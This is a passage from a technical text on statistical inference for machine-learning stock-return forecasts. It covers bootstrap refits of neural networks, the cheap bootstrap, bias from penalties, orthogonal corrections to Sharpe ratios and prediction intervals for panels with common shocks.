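Too few epochs leave the refitted network close to the original, and the interval is too narrow. Suppose each epoch closes a fraction $r$ of the remaining gap between the current forecast and the fully refitted one. After $k$ epochs, the forecast has moved by

$$1 - (1-r)^k$$

of the full distance, and the bootstrap standard error is too small by the same factor. The next table shows the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the average of the 500 stocks.

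| Epochs per refit | 30% of the gap closed per epoch | 10% per epoch | 2% per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 28% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 48% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 91% |

A real network closes different parts of the gap at different speeds. Training can raise every forecast by the same amount by changing just one constant in the output layer, but it has to adjust many weights together to change how much the forecast differs between high- and low-momentum stocks. The average over all stocks is therefore probably the easiest forecast for a short refit to update.

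The stock results are weak evidence that ten epochs were too few for single stocks. The cautious investor's portfolio was more volatile with bootstrap intervals than with closed-form ones, both for the 500 largest stocks and for larger groups. At the 50% level, the annual standard deviation was 15.2% using bootstrap intervals and 11.6% using closed-form ones for the 750 largest stocks, and 14.5% and 11.1% for the 1,000 largest. The bootstrap intervals were therefore probably narrower, but this could also be because the closed-form ones were too wide.

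An analyst can check $k$ directly:

1. Draw the multipliers for about 50 artificial data sets.
2. Train each refit for 80 epochs, and save its forecast after 10, 20, 40 and 80.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the 50 forecasts at each of these points.
4. Choose a $k$ beyond which the standard deviation hardly grows.

Because every $k$ uses the same multipliers, chance differences between draws do not hide the trend. In the simple model above, if doubling $k$ raises the spread by 5%, the spread at the smaller $k$ was 95% of its final value. A network with some slow directions will be further from its final spread than this calculation implies. The check should cover every type of forecast the analyst plans to report, including forecasts for single stocks and for differences between portfolios.

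A good $k$ for one data set may be wrong for another, because the number of weight updates per epoch depends on the number of observations and the batch size. Liao and colleagues used batches of 10,000 observations in the stock application. At that batch size, the panel of 500 stocks gives 12 updates per epoch, while a panel of 3,660 stocks over the same 240 months gives 88.

One refit with every multiplier set to 1 is also a useful check, because it uses the original data. If the forecast moves noticeably, either the original training had not finished or the optimiser is adding noise. Adam can add noise when it restarts, because its first update moves each weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient is.

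### Separating training randomness from data uncertainty

A k-step refit mostly leaves out training randomness. To measure it, the analyst trains the network about ten times on the real data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the batch order. The standard deviation of these forecasts estimates the spread due to training. To measure data uncertainty, the analyst keeps the seed fixed and changes the multipliers.

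Suppose the data contribute a standard error of 0.46 points to a forecast and the seed contributes 0.30. If the two are unrelated, the forecast of a single network has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.46^2 + 0.30^2} = 0.55.$$

An interval from the k-step bootstrap alone uses a standard error of 0.46 and has 90% coverage. The analyst can add the seed variance to the bootstrap variance, or reduce the seed variance by averaging several networks. Averaging ten networks lowers the total standard error to 0.47. The analyst must then refit all ten to the same artificial data in each draw. At 10 epochs per network, 100 draws take $100 \times 10 \times 10 = 10{,}000$ epochs.

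Fully retraining from a fresh random start in every draw mixes the two sources of variation. The refitted forecasts then have a standard deviation of about 0.55, which is right for a single network. But the usual bootstrap interval uses the distance between each refit and the original forecast, and that distance can include the seed effect twice, once from the refit and once from the original. The typical distance could be as large as $\sqrt{0.46^2 + 2 \times 0.30^2} = 0.63$, which would make the interval 14% too wide. Measuring the spread of the refits around their own average avoids the double counting.

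### Ensembles and methods that need few refits

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, consists of several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starts. Deep ensembles are popular because they improve forecasts and need few networks. A bootstrapped ensemble also resamples the rows for each network. Drawing rows with replacement leaves out about 37% of them for each network, which lowers accuracy. In 2020, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran reported that bootstrapped ensembles had no advantage over plain ones even after they allowed for this loss.

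That comparison evaluated prediction quality, not the coverage of confidence intervals. The members of a plain ensemble train on the same 240 months and share the same average shock, so their forecasts could agree to within 0.05 points when the true standard error is 0.46. An ensemble is a good way to reduce training randomness, but its spread does not measure data uncertainty. The wild bootstrap avoids the 37% loss because it keeps every row.

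Huang, Lam and Zhang separate training randomness from the other errors and remove most of it with one auxiliary network trained on specially constructed labels. With light resampling, their method produces intervals from as few as four trained networks. The theory assumes extremely wide networks and independent observations, so a panel would need a version that resamples whole periods.

A simpler method, the cheap bootstrap, comes from a 2022 proposal by Lam. It uses $B$ full refits, where $B$ can be as small as 1:

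$$\hat z \pm t_B\,S, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(\hat z^{*}_b - \hat z\bigr)^2}.$$

Here $t_B$ is the 97.5% point of the t distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. The method works because, in large samples, the real forecast error and the $B$ bootstrap gaps behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution. The t distribution then accounts exactly for the noise in $S$. The next table shows results for the 500 stocks, with one multiplier per month and 500 epochs for every fit.

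| Full refits | $t_B$ | Average half-width of the 95% interval | Total epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.71 | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.30 | 1.7 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 1.1 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.99 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.90 | 50,500 |

Five full refits take 3,000 epochs in total, twice as many as the k-step bootstrap with 100 draws, and give an interval about a quarter wider than 100 full refits would, but they avoid the unproved shortcut. The refits should reuse the original seed so that the gaps do not include extra training randomness. The width of an interval from five refits has a standard deviation of about 30% of its average.

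### How many draws a quantile needs

An interval based on the 95% quantile of the gaps depends on the few largest gaps. With 100 draws, only five lie beyond the quantile, so a different set of multipliers would have given a noticeably different interval. The table compares the noise in three estimates of the interval's width, assuming normally distributed forecasts.

| Draws | Gaps beyond the 95% quantile | Noise in the quantile | Noise in the standard deviation | Noise in the interquartile range |
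| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3% | 2% | 4% |

If a histogram of the forecasts looks normal, 1.96 times their standard deviation is the most precise choice, but a single refit that diverges can badly distort it. Liao and colleagues use the interquartile range because it is guaranteed in theory to converge to the right value, a guarantee the standard deviation lacks.

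Having only 240 months of shocks creates noise of about 5% of the standard error, which more draws cannot remove. When the analyst uses the standard deviation, going from 100 to 400 draws lowers the combined noise from about 8% to 6%. Further draws reduce it only slightly.

The number of draws also affects coverage slightly. In an ideal bootstrap with 99 draws, the real error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 gaps, so it falls below the 95th smallest gap with probability 95/100. With 100 draws, that probability is 95/101, or 94.1%. Using a number of draws such as 99, 199, 399 or 999 avoids this loss.

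### Overfitted residuals and early stopping

Refitting the network accounts only for the errors in the bootstrap sample. If the original network has absorbed 30% of every month's common shock, the residuals contain only 70% of it. The bootstrap standard error for the average stock then falls from 0.46 to 0.32, and coverage drops to 83%, no matter how many epochs or draws the analyst uses.

Held-out residuals solve this. The analyst splits the 240 months into five blocks of 48, trains a network on each set of four blocks, and computes the residuals for the block left out. These residuals replace the in-sample ones in the bootstrap, while the fitted values still come from the network trained on all the data. This adds five fits, or 2,500 epochs. Analysts who centre the residuals on zero should subtract one overall average, because subtracting each month's average would delete the common shocks.

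Early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling, complicates the choice of $k$. A network that stopped after 30 epochs has responded only partly to the noise in its data. If its refits run for 100 epochs, they respond more strongly than the original did, and the spread of their forecasts may grow well past the right value. The number of epochs in the original training is therefore a sensible upper limit for $k$. To check whether a smaller $k$ is enough, the analyst can fully retrain the network on about 20 of the artificial data sets, using the original seed and number of epochs, and compare the spread of these forecasts with that of the short refits on the same data sets.

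### Bootstraps for random-weight networks

Refitting takes much less computation when only the last layer changes. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, study networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training estimates only the output coefficients, by least squares with a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Each refit therefore only requires solving a system of linear equations.

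The experiments compared three bootstraps on simulated data with one predictor and independent errors. The residual and wild bootstraps generate new outcomes and refit the output layer. The score bootstrap multiplies each observation's contribution to the forecast error by a random number and adds up the results, without refitting. For a forecast at a single point, this amounts to using a closed-form standard error. Each experiment had 1,000 simulated samples and 1,000 bootstrap draws, and the intervals were checked at 31 values of the predictor.

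All three worked fairly well on a smooth function. On two harder functions, the residual bootstrap generally had the highest coverage. The type of neuron mattered more than the choice of bootstrap. Near a sharp peak in one function, the intervals for networks with piecewise-linear ReLU neurons sometimes had coverage below 50%, and networks with smooth tanh neurons did better. Refitting with the same hidden neurons cannot reveal a peak that those neurons cannot represent.

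The experiments also show that a penalty can sharply reduce coverage. Ballarin and colleagues computed closed-form 95% intervals for the integral of the squared function under different ridge penalties. A penalty of $10^{-6}$ gave 95% coverage with 3,000 observations. With a penalty of $10^{-2}$, coverage fell from 58% with 100 observations to 0.3% with 3,000, because more data narrowed the interval around an estimate that the penalty had pulled away from the truth. Coverage was also very poor in their bootstrap experiments with the larger penalty.

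The way they built the intervals may be part of the reason. If the true peak is 2.0 and the penalty lowers the estimate to 1.8, the artificial data have a peak of 1.8, and the same penalty lowers the refits to about 1.62. Their intervals run between quantiles of the refitted forecasts, so the interval centres on 1.62, further from the truth than the original estimate. Adding the gap of 0.18 between the original estimate and the refits to the original estimate would centre the interval on about 1.98 instead. This correction works only if the penalty has its full effect on the refits, and a few extra epochs may not be enough for that.

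The theory in the paper does not cover the bootstrap, and the comparison does not include common shocks or correlation over time. Since the refit is a linear regression, it would be easy to give all units in a period the same multiplier. For an ordinary trained network, the analyst could freeze the hidden layers and refit only the output layer. The stock network of Liao and colleagues has eight neurons in its last hidden layer, so the refit would estimate nine coefficients. Refitting only the output layer leaves out the uncertainty in the hidden layers, so the resulting standard error is best treated as a quick lower estimate.

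### Deep Bootstrap

Chang and colleagues go in the opposite direction and make each refit more expensive. The diffusion model that generates their artificial outcomes also produces the forecast, so the analyst has to train a new one for every draw. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the diffusion model on the real data. The forecast at $x$ is the average of many outcomes that the model generates for that $x$.
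2. Generate one new outcome for every observation, keeping the original predictors.
3. Train a new diffusion model on these outcomes, and compute its forecast in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and build the interval from the gaps between the new forecasts and the original.

They tested it on five simulated regressions with 5 or 10 predictors, about 100,000 to 200,000 training observations and 200 draws. Every refit was a full training run, with the number of epochs fixed at the value chosen for the first model. The 95% intervals had coverage of 93.8% to 94.8%.

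These figures are the share of 2,500 test points that fell inside the intervals from one fitted model, not coverage across repeated samples. That share may be a reasonable substitute when errors are independent. It would be misleading in a panel with common shocks, because one run of shocks shifts the forecasts for all test points together, and the share could be close to 0% or 100%.

The bootstrap spread also did not closely match the actual errors. In the five experiments, the average squared gap between the refitted and original forecasts was 1.3 to 4 times the average squared error of the original forecast. Intervals with good average coverage can therefore still be too wide at some points and too narrow at others.

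The theory is also incomplete. Chang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the bootstrap gaps approaches that of the real errors as the sample grows. But both distributions shrink towards zero, so they would come close even if one were always ten times as wide as the other. To show that the intervals have the right coverage, Chang and colleagues assume that the two distributions also match after rescaling.

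The method allows only independent observations, and the paper leaves time series to future work. Extending the method to stocks would be hard because the model would have to generate all 500 returns for a month together and would have only 240 months to learn from.

### Whether to repeat the tuning

None of the refits so far repeat the search for the best settings. Liao and colleagues chose between two penalty values for their stock network, so repeating that search would double the computation for full retraining. The k-step bootstrap cannot change the network's size, because it starts from the network already selected.

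Repeating the search may not reproduce the original choice. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that cross-validation on time series is generally biased in finite samples, even when past data cannot predict the errors. For example, if a model predicts each month's outcome from the previous month's, leaving March out of training does not remove its influence. The March outcome is still the predictor for April, so the fitted model still depends on the March error. The size of the bias differs between candidate models, so it can change which one is selected, although it disappears in large samples.

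If a bootstrap keeps the predictors fixed, the artificial March error never affects April's predictor, so the search on the artificial data would have a different bias from the real search. Lusompa suggests block cross-validation, which also leaves out neighbouring observations. This suits panels too if every block contains all units.

An alternative that takes little computation is to compare the forecasts of the settings that performed almost as well as the best one. Suppose two settings performed almost equally well, with forecasts of 0.9 and 1.1 points, and either could have been chosen with another sample. The choice between them adds a standard deviation of 0.1, which raises a standard error of 0.46 only to 0.47. If the forecasts were 0.4 and 1.6, the choice would add a standard deviation of 0.6, more than the common shocks do. Averaging the forecasts of the leading settings would then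 be better than picking one.

### Forests, boosted trees and the lasso

A random forest has no trained weights to start from, so each refit has to grow new trees, which is usually fast enough to do in full. Deep trees fit their training data closely, which makes the training residuals too small. Analysts therefore often use out-of-bag residuals, which are computed using only the trees that were not trained on that observation. In a panel, these residuals are reliable only if each tree's training sample leaves out whole months.

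There is also a way to avoid refitting a forest. Wager, Hastie and Efron studied an estimate in 2014 that uses only the trees already in it. If each tree trains on months drawn with replacement, the version for common shocks is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Cov}_b\bigl(n_{b,t},\, \hat g_b(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $n_{b,t}$ is how often tree $b$ drew month $t$, $\hat g_b(x)$ is that tree's forecast, and the covariance is across trees. With too few trees, random noise in the covariances makes the estimate too large. Drawing single rows instead of months would repeat the mistake of the naive bootstrap.

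Boosted trees have a version of the k-step bootstrap. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain, so the analyst can keep the original trees and add $k$ more fitted to the artificial outcomes. With the common learning rate of 0.1, each new tree closes about 10% of the remaining gap in the average forecast. Ten trees give the 80% coverage in the first table, and closing 99% of the gap takes 44. As with early stopping, $k$ should not exceed the original number of trees.

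The lasso is easy to refit because its loss function has no separate local minima. A refit from the original solution quickly reaches the exact answer, whatever the random seed. Bootstrapping it is harder because the penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. Chatterjee and Lahiri proved in 2010 that the residual bootstrap for the lasso is inconsistent when some true coefficients are zero. The fitted model gives some of these coefficients small non-zero values, and estimates behave differently around such values than around zero. Chatterjee and Lahiri therefore set small coefficients to zero before generating the artificial data. For a forecast, another option is to correct the lasso's shrinkage first and then compute a standard error that adds up the weighted residuals by month.

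## Bias that resampling does not reveal

A bootstrap with the right resampling unit gives an interval of the right width, but the interval is still centred on the forecast. If the network's forecasts are too low on average over repeated samples, the interval is too low as well. As with the household whose heaters reach full power, the bootstrap cannot fully correct this bias, because it uses the fitted function in place of the true one.

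### How much coverage a bias costs

Suppose high-momentum stocks truly return 0.4 points a month more than low-momentum stocks, and an unpenalised network estimates this difference with a standard error of 0.4. A penalty on large weights pulls the estimate towards zero, and forecasts are most accurate when the penalty halves it. The estimate then averages 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and its root-mean-square error falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so an analyst tuning the penalty on held-out data would be right to choose it. But the estimate is now too low by an average of 0.2, or one standard error, so a 95% interval whose width correctly reflects the standard error contains the true difference only 83% of the time.

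If the bias is $b$ standard errors and the estimate is normally distributed, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is $\Phi(1.96-b)-\Phi(-1.96-b)$:

| Bias in standard errors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 95% | 94% | 92% | 83% | 48% | 15% |

More data make the problem worse, as in the earlier ridge-penalty experiments. With four times as many months and the same proportional shrinkage, the standard error in the example falls to 0.1 but the bias remains 0.2, so coverage drops to 48%.

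Refitting with the same penalty reveals part of the bias that the penalty causes, half of it in this example, but none of the bias that arises because the network cannot represent the true function.

Bias lowers coverage most when the analyst compares stocks. A fully trained least-squares network with a free constant matches the average outcome in the sample, so its forecast for the average stock has little bias. Its forecasts for particular types of stock can still be biased, and market-wide shocks partly cancel when one forecast is subtracted from another, which makes the standard error of the difference small. In the panel of 500 stocks over 240 months, a bias of 0.2 points lowers coverage to 93% for the average stock, where the standard error is 0.46. The same bias lowers coverage to 86% for the difference between stocks with exposures of 1.5 and 1, where the standard error is 0.23. The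 simulation by Liao and colleagues tested only the average over all stocks, so it is weak evidence that bias is negligible for other forecasts.

### The size conditions and a real network

The theorem that justifies resampling whole periods rules out such biases by assumption. Liao and colleagues require the network to change in two ways as the number of months grows:

- Its approximation bias must vanish. At the characteristics of the stocks in the forecast, the gap between the true function and the best one the network can represent must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, so that it becomes negligible next to the standard error. The largest gap at any value of the predictors must shrink faster than $1/T$.
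- Its complexity must stay limited. A measure of flexibility, $p$, multiplied by $\log(NT)$, must become small relative to $\sqrt T$. For a network with maximum width $J$ and depth $L$, $p$ is at most proportional to $J^2L^2$.

A larger network makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The next table compares the simulated network with the one that Liao and colleagues trained on stocks, using a training window that grew from 18 years to 56.

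| Network | Months | $\sqrt T$ | Weights | $J^2L^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 240 | 15 | 369 | 144 |
| Stocks, first training window | 216 | 15 | 4,641 | 9,216 |
| Stocks, last training window | 672 | 26 | 4,641 | 9,216 |

Common shocks make the month the relevant unit for judging the size of the stock network, which has seven weights per month in the last window and 21 in the first. The network is small only by the usual count of individual observations, of which the last window has roughly 500 per weight.

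These numbers do not prove that the intervals are wrong. An asymptotic condition describes a sequence of ever larger samples and networks, so no single sample can satisfy or violate it. It also leaves the constants unspecified. With a constant of 1, the condition would allow fewer than two coefficients for 672 months, too few even for a straight line. The proof bounds the error of the worst function in the class, and the actual error may be far smaller. Penalties and short training also keep a network from using all its flexibility. The simulated network had far more weights than $\sqrt T$, and its standard errors were still accurate.

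The conditions imply that the simulation is not informative about the stock network, which has 13 times as many weights and 64 times the value of $J^2L^2$, with about the same number of months in its first window. A simulation with the larger network and forecasts for single stocks would be more convincing. A simpler check is to train networks of half and twice the width on the real data. If their forecasts differ by much less than a standard error, the size of the network is probably not a large source of bias.

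The theory does not cover overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than observations. Liao and colleagues mention work by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou that finds such models useful for portfolios, but they leave intervals for them to future research. If the model fits every return exactly, every residual is zero and the wild bootstrap produces an interval of zero width. Using held-out residuals would give the interval some width, but the theorem would still not apply.

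### Why adding stocks may not help

Barendse and Cheng argue in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* that pooling thousands of stocks need not make a network's errors negligible. Their bound on a pooled network's error does not improve as stocks are added. An interest rate takes only 240 values in 240 months, whether the panel has 50 stocks or 5,000, so the network has 240 points from which to learn its effect. Characteristics that move together across stocks cause a similar problem. In US data, the correlation over time between two firms' market-value ranks is at least 0.3 in absolute value for 62% of pairs.

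The target is the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio rule that uses the true expected returns, which the analyst has to estimate. In one example, the rule invests in an equally weighted index in proportion to its expected return, which is a linear function of a market-wide predictor plus a small cubic term. The pooled regression fits only the linear part, so a bootstrap based on the fitted regression could not recover the cubic term.

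Let $a$ be the size of the missing curve and $\lambda$ the share of the variance of the linear signal that comes from the market-wide predictor. With $T$ months for training and another $T$ for evaluation, the approximate biases of the usual Sharpe ratio and of their corrected version are

$$\frac{\sqrt3}{2\sqrt\lambda}\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{29}{4\sqrt2\,\lambda}\,a^2 .$$

Both estimates have a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.75/T}$. The next table uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $T = 240$.

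| Share of the signal's variance that the line misses | Bias of usual estimate, in standard errors | Coverage | Bias of corrected estimate, in standard errors | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04% | 0.4 | 93% | 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 1.1 | 81% | 0.5 | 93% |
| 1% | 2.2 | 41% | 1.8 | 55% |

Missing only 0.25% of the signal lowers coverage to 81%. The correction helps because it replaces $a$ with $a^2$, but $a^2$ has a larger coefficient. By these formulas, the corrected estimate is more biased than the uncorrected one once the line misses more than about 1.4% of the signal.

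### How an orthogonal correction works

The correction is easiest to follow for the average return of the market-timing rule. Let $m$ be the forecast of the index return and $R$ the return that follows, so that the rule earns $m \times R$. Suppose the true expected return is 1. A rule that used it would earn 1 on average, but a rule that uses a forecast of 1.1 earns 1.1. The correction has three steps:

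1. Find how much the result changes when the forecast changes slightly. Here the result is $mR$, so it changes by $R$ per unit of $m$, and the best estimate of $R$ is $m$.
2. Multiply this slope by the surprise, $R - m$.
3. Add the product to the original result, which gives $mR + m(R-m) = 2mR - m^2$.

With a forecast of 1.1, the corrected average is $2.2 - 1.21 = 0.99$. With a forecast of 0.9, the uncorrected average is 0.9 and the corrected one is again 0.99. If the forecast is right, the surprises average zero and the correction changes nothing on average. If the forecast is 0.1 too high, the surprises average −0.1, and the correction offsets the error except for its square, 0.01. Statisticians call an estimate Neyman-orthogonal when small forecast errors cancel to first order in this way.

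The method requires no bootstrap, but the surprises must come from months after the training period. A network's training residuals average about zero by construction, even where its forecasts for new months are biased. Computing the Sharpe ratio also requires the average squared return, which can be corrected similarly using the covariance matrix of the errors.

Orthogonality lets the network be less accurate. Its forecast errors must shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. For 240 months, these thresholds are about 0.25 and 0.06. Barendse and Cheng prove that a pooled network can learn faster than $T^{-1/4}$ if the true function has more bounded derivatives than there are predictors. With 94 firm characteristics, the function needs more than 94 bounded derivatives, which no one can confirm from data.

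### Evidence on the corrected Sharpe ratio

Barendse and Cheng simulated 780 months of returns with 25 predictors, of which three mattered and one was the same for all stocks. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on 360 months, used 60 for validation and computed Sharpe ratios on the last 360. The table shows how often, across 1,000 samples, a 5% test rejected the true Sharpe ratio at the middle of their three settings for the common predictor's importance. The long-short portfolio buys roughly the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the lowest tenth.

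| Stocks | Market timing, usual test | Market timing, corrected | Long-short, usual test | Long-short, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10.5% | 5.3% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| 150 | 24.9% | 4.5% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 250 | 35.3% | 5.1% | 13.4% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 42.0% | 6.2% | 14.4% | 4.8% |

The usual market-timing test gets worse as stocks are added, because its standard error shrinks as the index becomes less noisy, while the network's error about the common predictor remains. Common shocks cannot explain this, because the return errors in this simulation were independent across stocks.

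The design favors the correction in some ways. The signal explained 5% of the variance of returns, whereas the best network in the stock data explained 0.33% out of sample. The results for the long-short portfolio also depend on how smoothly its weights change near the cutoffs, because the correction uses the slope of the weights, and a strict top-tenth rule has no slope at the cutoff. The proofs allow any dependence between the stocks' predictors but require the eigenvalues of the errors' covariance matrix to stay bounded as stocks are added. A market-wide shock violates this because it makes the largest eigenvalue grow in proportion to the number of stocks.

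Barendse and Cheng also reanalysed Gu, Kelly and Xiu's comparison of machine-learning stock forecasts. They used nine methods to forecast returns over the 420 months from 1987 to 2021, with about 2.86 million stock-month observations. For strategies that time the S&P 500 index, the Sharpe ratio differed significantly from zero for all nine methods under the usual test, but for only six under the corrected test. For a network with two hidden layers, the correction changed the estimated Sharpe ratio only from 0.492 to 0.487, but raised its standard error from 0.196 to 0.273. If the larger standard error is right, the usual 95% interval has about 84% coverage. None of the nine timing strategies significantly outperformed a passive index under either test.

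The long-short portfolios held up better. Five of the nine methods significantly outperformed all three passive benchmarks under both tests. The correction lowered the Sharpe ratio of the best method, a network with one hidden layer, from 2.20 to 2.17, and also lowered its standard error. For S&P 500 timing, the correction raised standard errors by 29% to 43% for networks with two to five hidden layers and lowered them for the simpler methods. An analyst therefore can't replace the correction with a rule of thumb such as widening every interval by a third.

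### When the training and evaluation losses differ

Bias also affects estimates of a forecasting method's accuracy. In *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning*, Escanciano and Parra (2024) study when the usual interval for expected loss, the average loss on a test sample plus or minus two standard errors, is valid. Their target is the expected loss of the ideal forecast that training aims for. For the interval to be valid, small changes to that forecast must not change the expected loss to first order, and the model must learn fast enough.

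In their simplest example, a linear model is correct and the errors are normal, but the estimated coefficients are slightly wrong. If the error variance is 1 and the mean squared gap between the estimated and ideal forecasts is 0.1, the average squared error on the test sample is 0.1 too high. With 240 test periods, 0.1 equals one standard error, so coverage is 83%. With 60 test periods, the standard error doubles and coverage is 92%. This is consistent with their advice to keep the test sample small relative to the training sample, although a smaller test sample widens the interval.

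The requirement on small changes usually holds when training and evaluation use the same loss, because the ideal forecast then minimises that loss. It can fail when they differ. Suppose a utility trains a model of daily demand by least squares, but its cost is the squared error, doubled when demand exceeds the forecast. If the ideal least-squares forecast has normal errors with variance 1, it costs 1.50 a day on average. The average cost is 1.435 if forecasts are 0.1 higher than the ideal and 1.595 if they are 0.1 lower, so estimation error can make the method look better or worse than it is.

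*Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (Quaini, 2026) corrects for this bias much as it does for the Sharpe ratio. Near the ideal forecast, the utility's average cost falls by 0.80 for each unit increase in the forecast. The corrected cost of a day is therefore the actual cost minus 0.80 times the surprise (demand minus forecast). It averages 1.515 whether the forecasts are 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. For a model with many parameters, the analyst must estimate a separate multiplier for each parameter's training condition. The multipliers come from the slope of the evaluation loss and the curvature of the training loss. The method works if errors in both the forecasts and the multipliers shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of evaluation dates.

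Resampling the uncorrected daily costs would not solve the problem. Every resample draws from the same shifted costs, so the bootstrap averages centre on 1.435 instead of 1.50. Over 1,000 days, the average cost has a standard error of about 0.07, roughly the size of the shift that a forecast error of 0.1 causes. In Quaini's simulations of lasso forecasts and of networks that forecast probabilities, the correction substantially reduced size distortion, the gap between how often a test rejects a true hypothesis and how often it should. Bootstrapping the uncorrected scores did not reduce it as much.

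After adjustment for false rejections, the corrected test detected some real differences between lasso forecasts more often than the uncorrected test, but detected some large differences in the network design less often. The correction is unnecessary for an analyst who only wants to know how one trained network will perform, because that network's errors are part of what the analyst wants to measure.

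### Correcting the forecast itself

The Sharpe ratio and the expected loss are averages over many periods, whereas a forecast is the value of a function at one point. A similar correction for a forecast adds the residuals to it, using the weights from the closed-form standard error. In the household example, suppose a penalty halves the slope of the line, which lowers the forecast from 16 to 13. The residuals become −1, −4, 2, 2 and 1. Multiplied by their weights in the least-squares forecast (−0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), they add up to 3, and adding this to 13 restores the forecast of 16.

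For a pooled network, the corresponding sum is $\sum_{i,t} a_{i,t}\,\hat e_{i,t}$, with weights from the Fourier regression. It is the forecast that the Fourier regression would make if it were fitted to the network's residuals. If the sum is 0.05 points and the standard error is 0.46, the residuals contain little that sine and cosine waves can fit. If the sum is 0.4, the possible bias is nearly as large as the standard error, and the analyst should train the network for longer, weaken the penalty or add the sum to the forecast. The check misses any pattern that neither model can represent. Liao and colleagues do not study this use of the weights.

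Adding the sum also restores the variance that the penalty removed. In the momentum example, the correction raises the standard error from 0.2 back to 0.4. The analyst can still use the penalised forecast for decisions, but the interval should centre on the corrected one. Every bootstrap refit should include the same correction so that the interval has the right width.

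## Prediction intervals for the outcome, and how to test coverage

A bias of 0.2 points a month can make a confidence interval for the difference between two groups of stocks unreliable, but it hardly affects an interval for next month's return, because next month's shock is much larger. In the panel of 500 stocks over 240 months, an interval for the average stock's return next month has to extend about 13.9 points to either side of the forecast, compared with 0.9 for an interval for its expected return. An interval for the outcome is also easier to check, because we observe the outcome a month later.

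### Adding the future error

For a portfolio with weights $w_i$, the gap between next month's return and the forecast is

$$y_{T+1} - \hat z = (z - \hat z) + \sum_i w_i\, e_{i,T+1},$$

the estimation error plus the future error. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, split the expected squared error of a pooled linear forecast in the same way, with the squared bias as a further part. In their theory the links between units fade with distance, so the estimation variance of a pooled forecast shrinks in proportion to $1/(NT)$. A common shock does not fade with distance. For the average of the 500 stocks, the variance is

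$$\underbrace{\frac{50}{240} + \frac{50}{120{,}000}}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{50 + \frac{50}{500}}_{\text{future error}} = 50.3 .$$

The standard deviation is 7.09, so the 95% prediction interval is ±13.9 (1.96 standard deviations). Treating the errors as independent gives a variance of about 0.2 and an interval of ±0.88, which contains the outcome in about 10% of months. This narrower interval is easy to confuse with the correct confidence interval for the expected return, which happens to have almost the same width.

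| Outcome next month | Correct 95% interval | Interval if errors are treated as independent | Actual coverage of the latter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stock | ±19.6 | ±19.6 | 95% |
| Average of all 500 stocks | ±13.9 | ±0.88 | 10% |
| Average of 250 stocks minus average of the other 250 | ±1.24 | ±1.75 | 99% |

For one stock's prediction interval, only the total variance of its error matters, so ignoring that the common shock is shared with other stocks does no harm. The shock cancels in the difference between two halves of the market, so treating the errors as independent makes that interval too wide.

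The bootstrap can produce all three intervals from the same draws:

1. Train the network, and compute the forecast $\hat z$ and the held-out residuals.
2. Refit the network with one multiplier per month, and keep the forecast $\hat z^*$ from each refit.
3. Draw one past month $s$ at random, and give every stock its own residual from that month.
4. Compute $R^* = \hat z + \sum_i w_i\,\hat e_{i,s} - \hat z^*$. This imitates the gap between the outcome and the forecast, which Wu and Politis call the predictive root.
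5. Pair every refit with many different months. Add the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of $R^*$ to $\hat z$ to get the ends of the interval.

The third step puts the common shock into the forecast because all 500 residuals come from the same month. For any of today's stocks that were not listed in month $s$, the analyst can regress that month's residuals on the characteristics, evaluate the regression at each missing stock's current characteristics to get the common part, and add an idiosyncratic residual from a similar stock.

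The residuals in the third step should not have random multipliers. An estimate averages many errors, but next month's outcome depends on a single shock, so the shape of that shock's distribution matters. Multiplying a normal shock by a normal multiplier makes the 95% interval about 11% too wide, and random sign flips turn half of the past crashes into booms.

In this example, leaving out the refits would narrow the interval only from ±13.90 to ±13.87. The quality of the residuals matters far more. With the overfitted residuals of the earlier example, which contain only 70% of each month's shock, the interval shrinks to about ±9.8. Even with good residuals, the width estimated from 240 months has noise of about 6%, because only about 12 of those months lie beyond the 95% limit.

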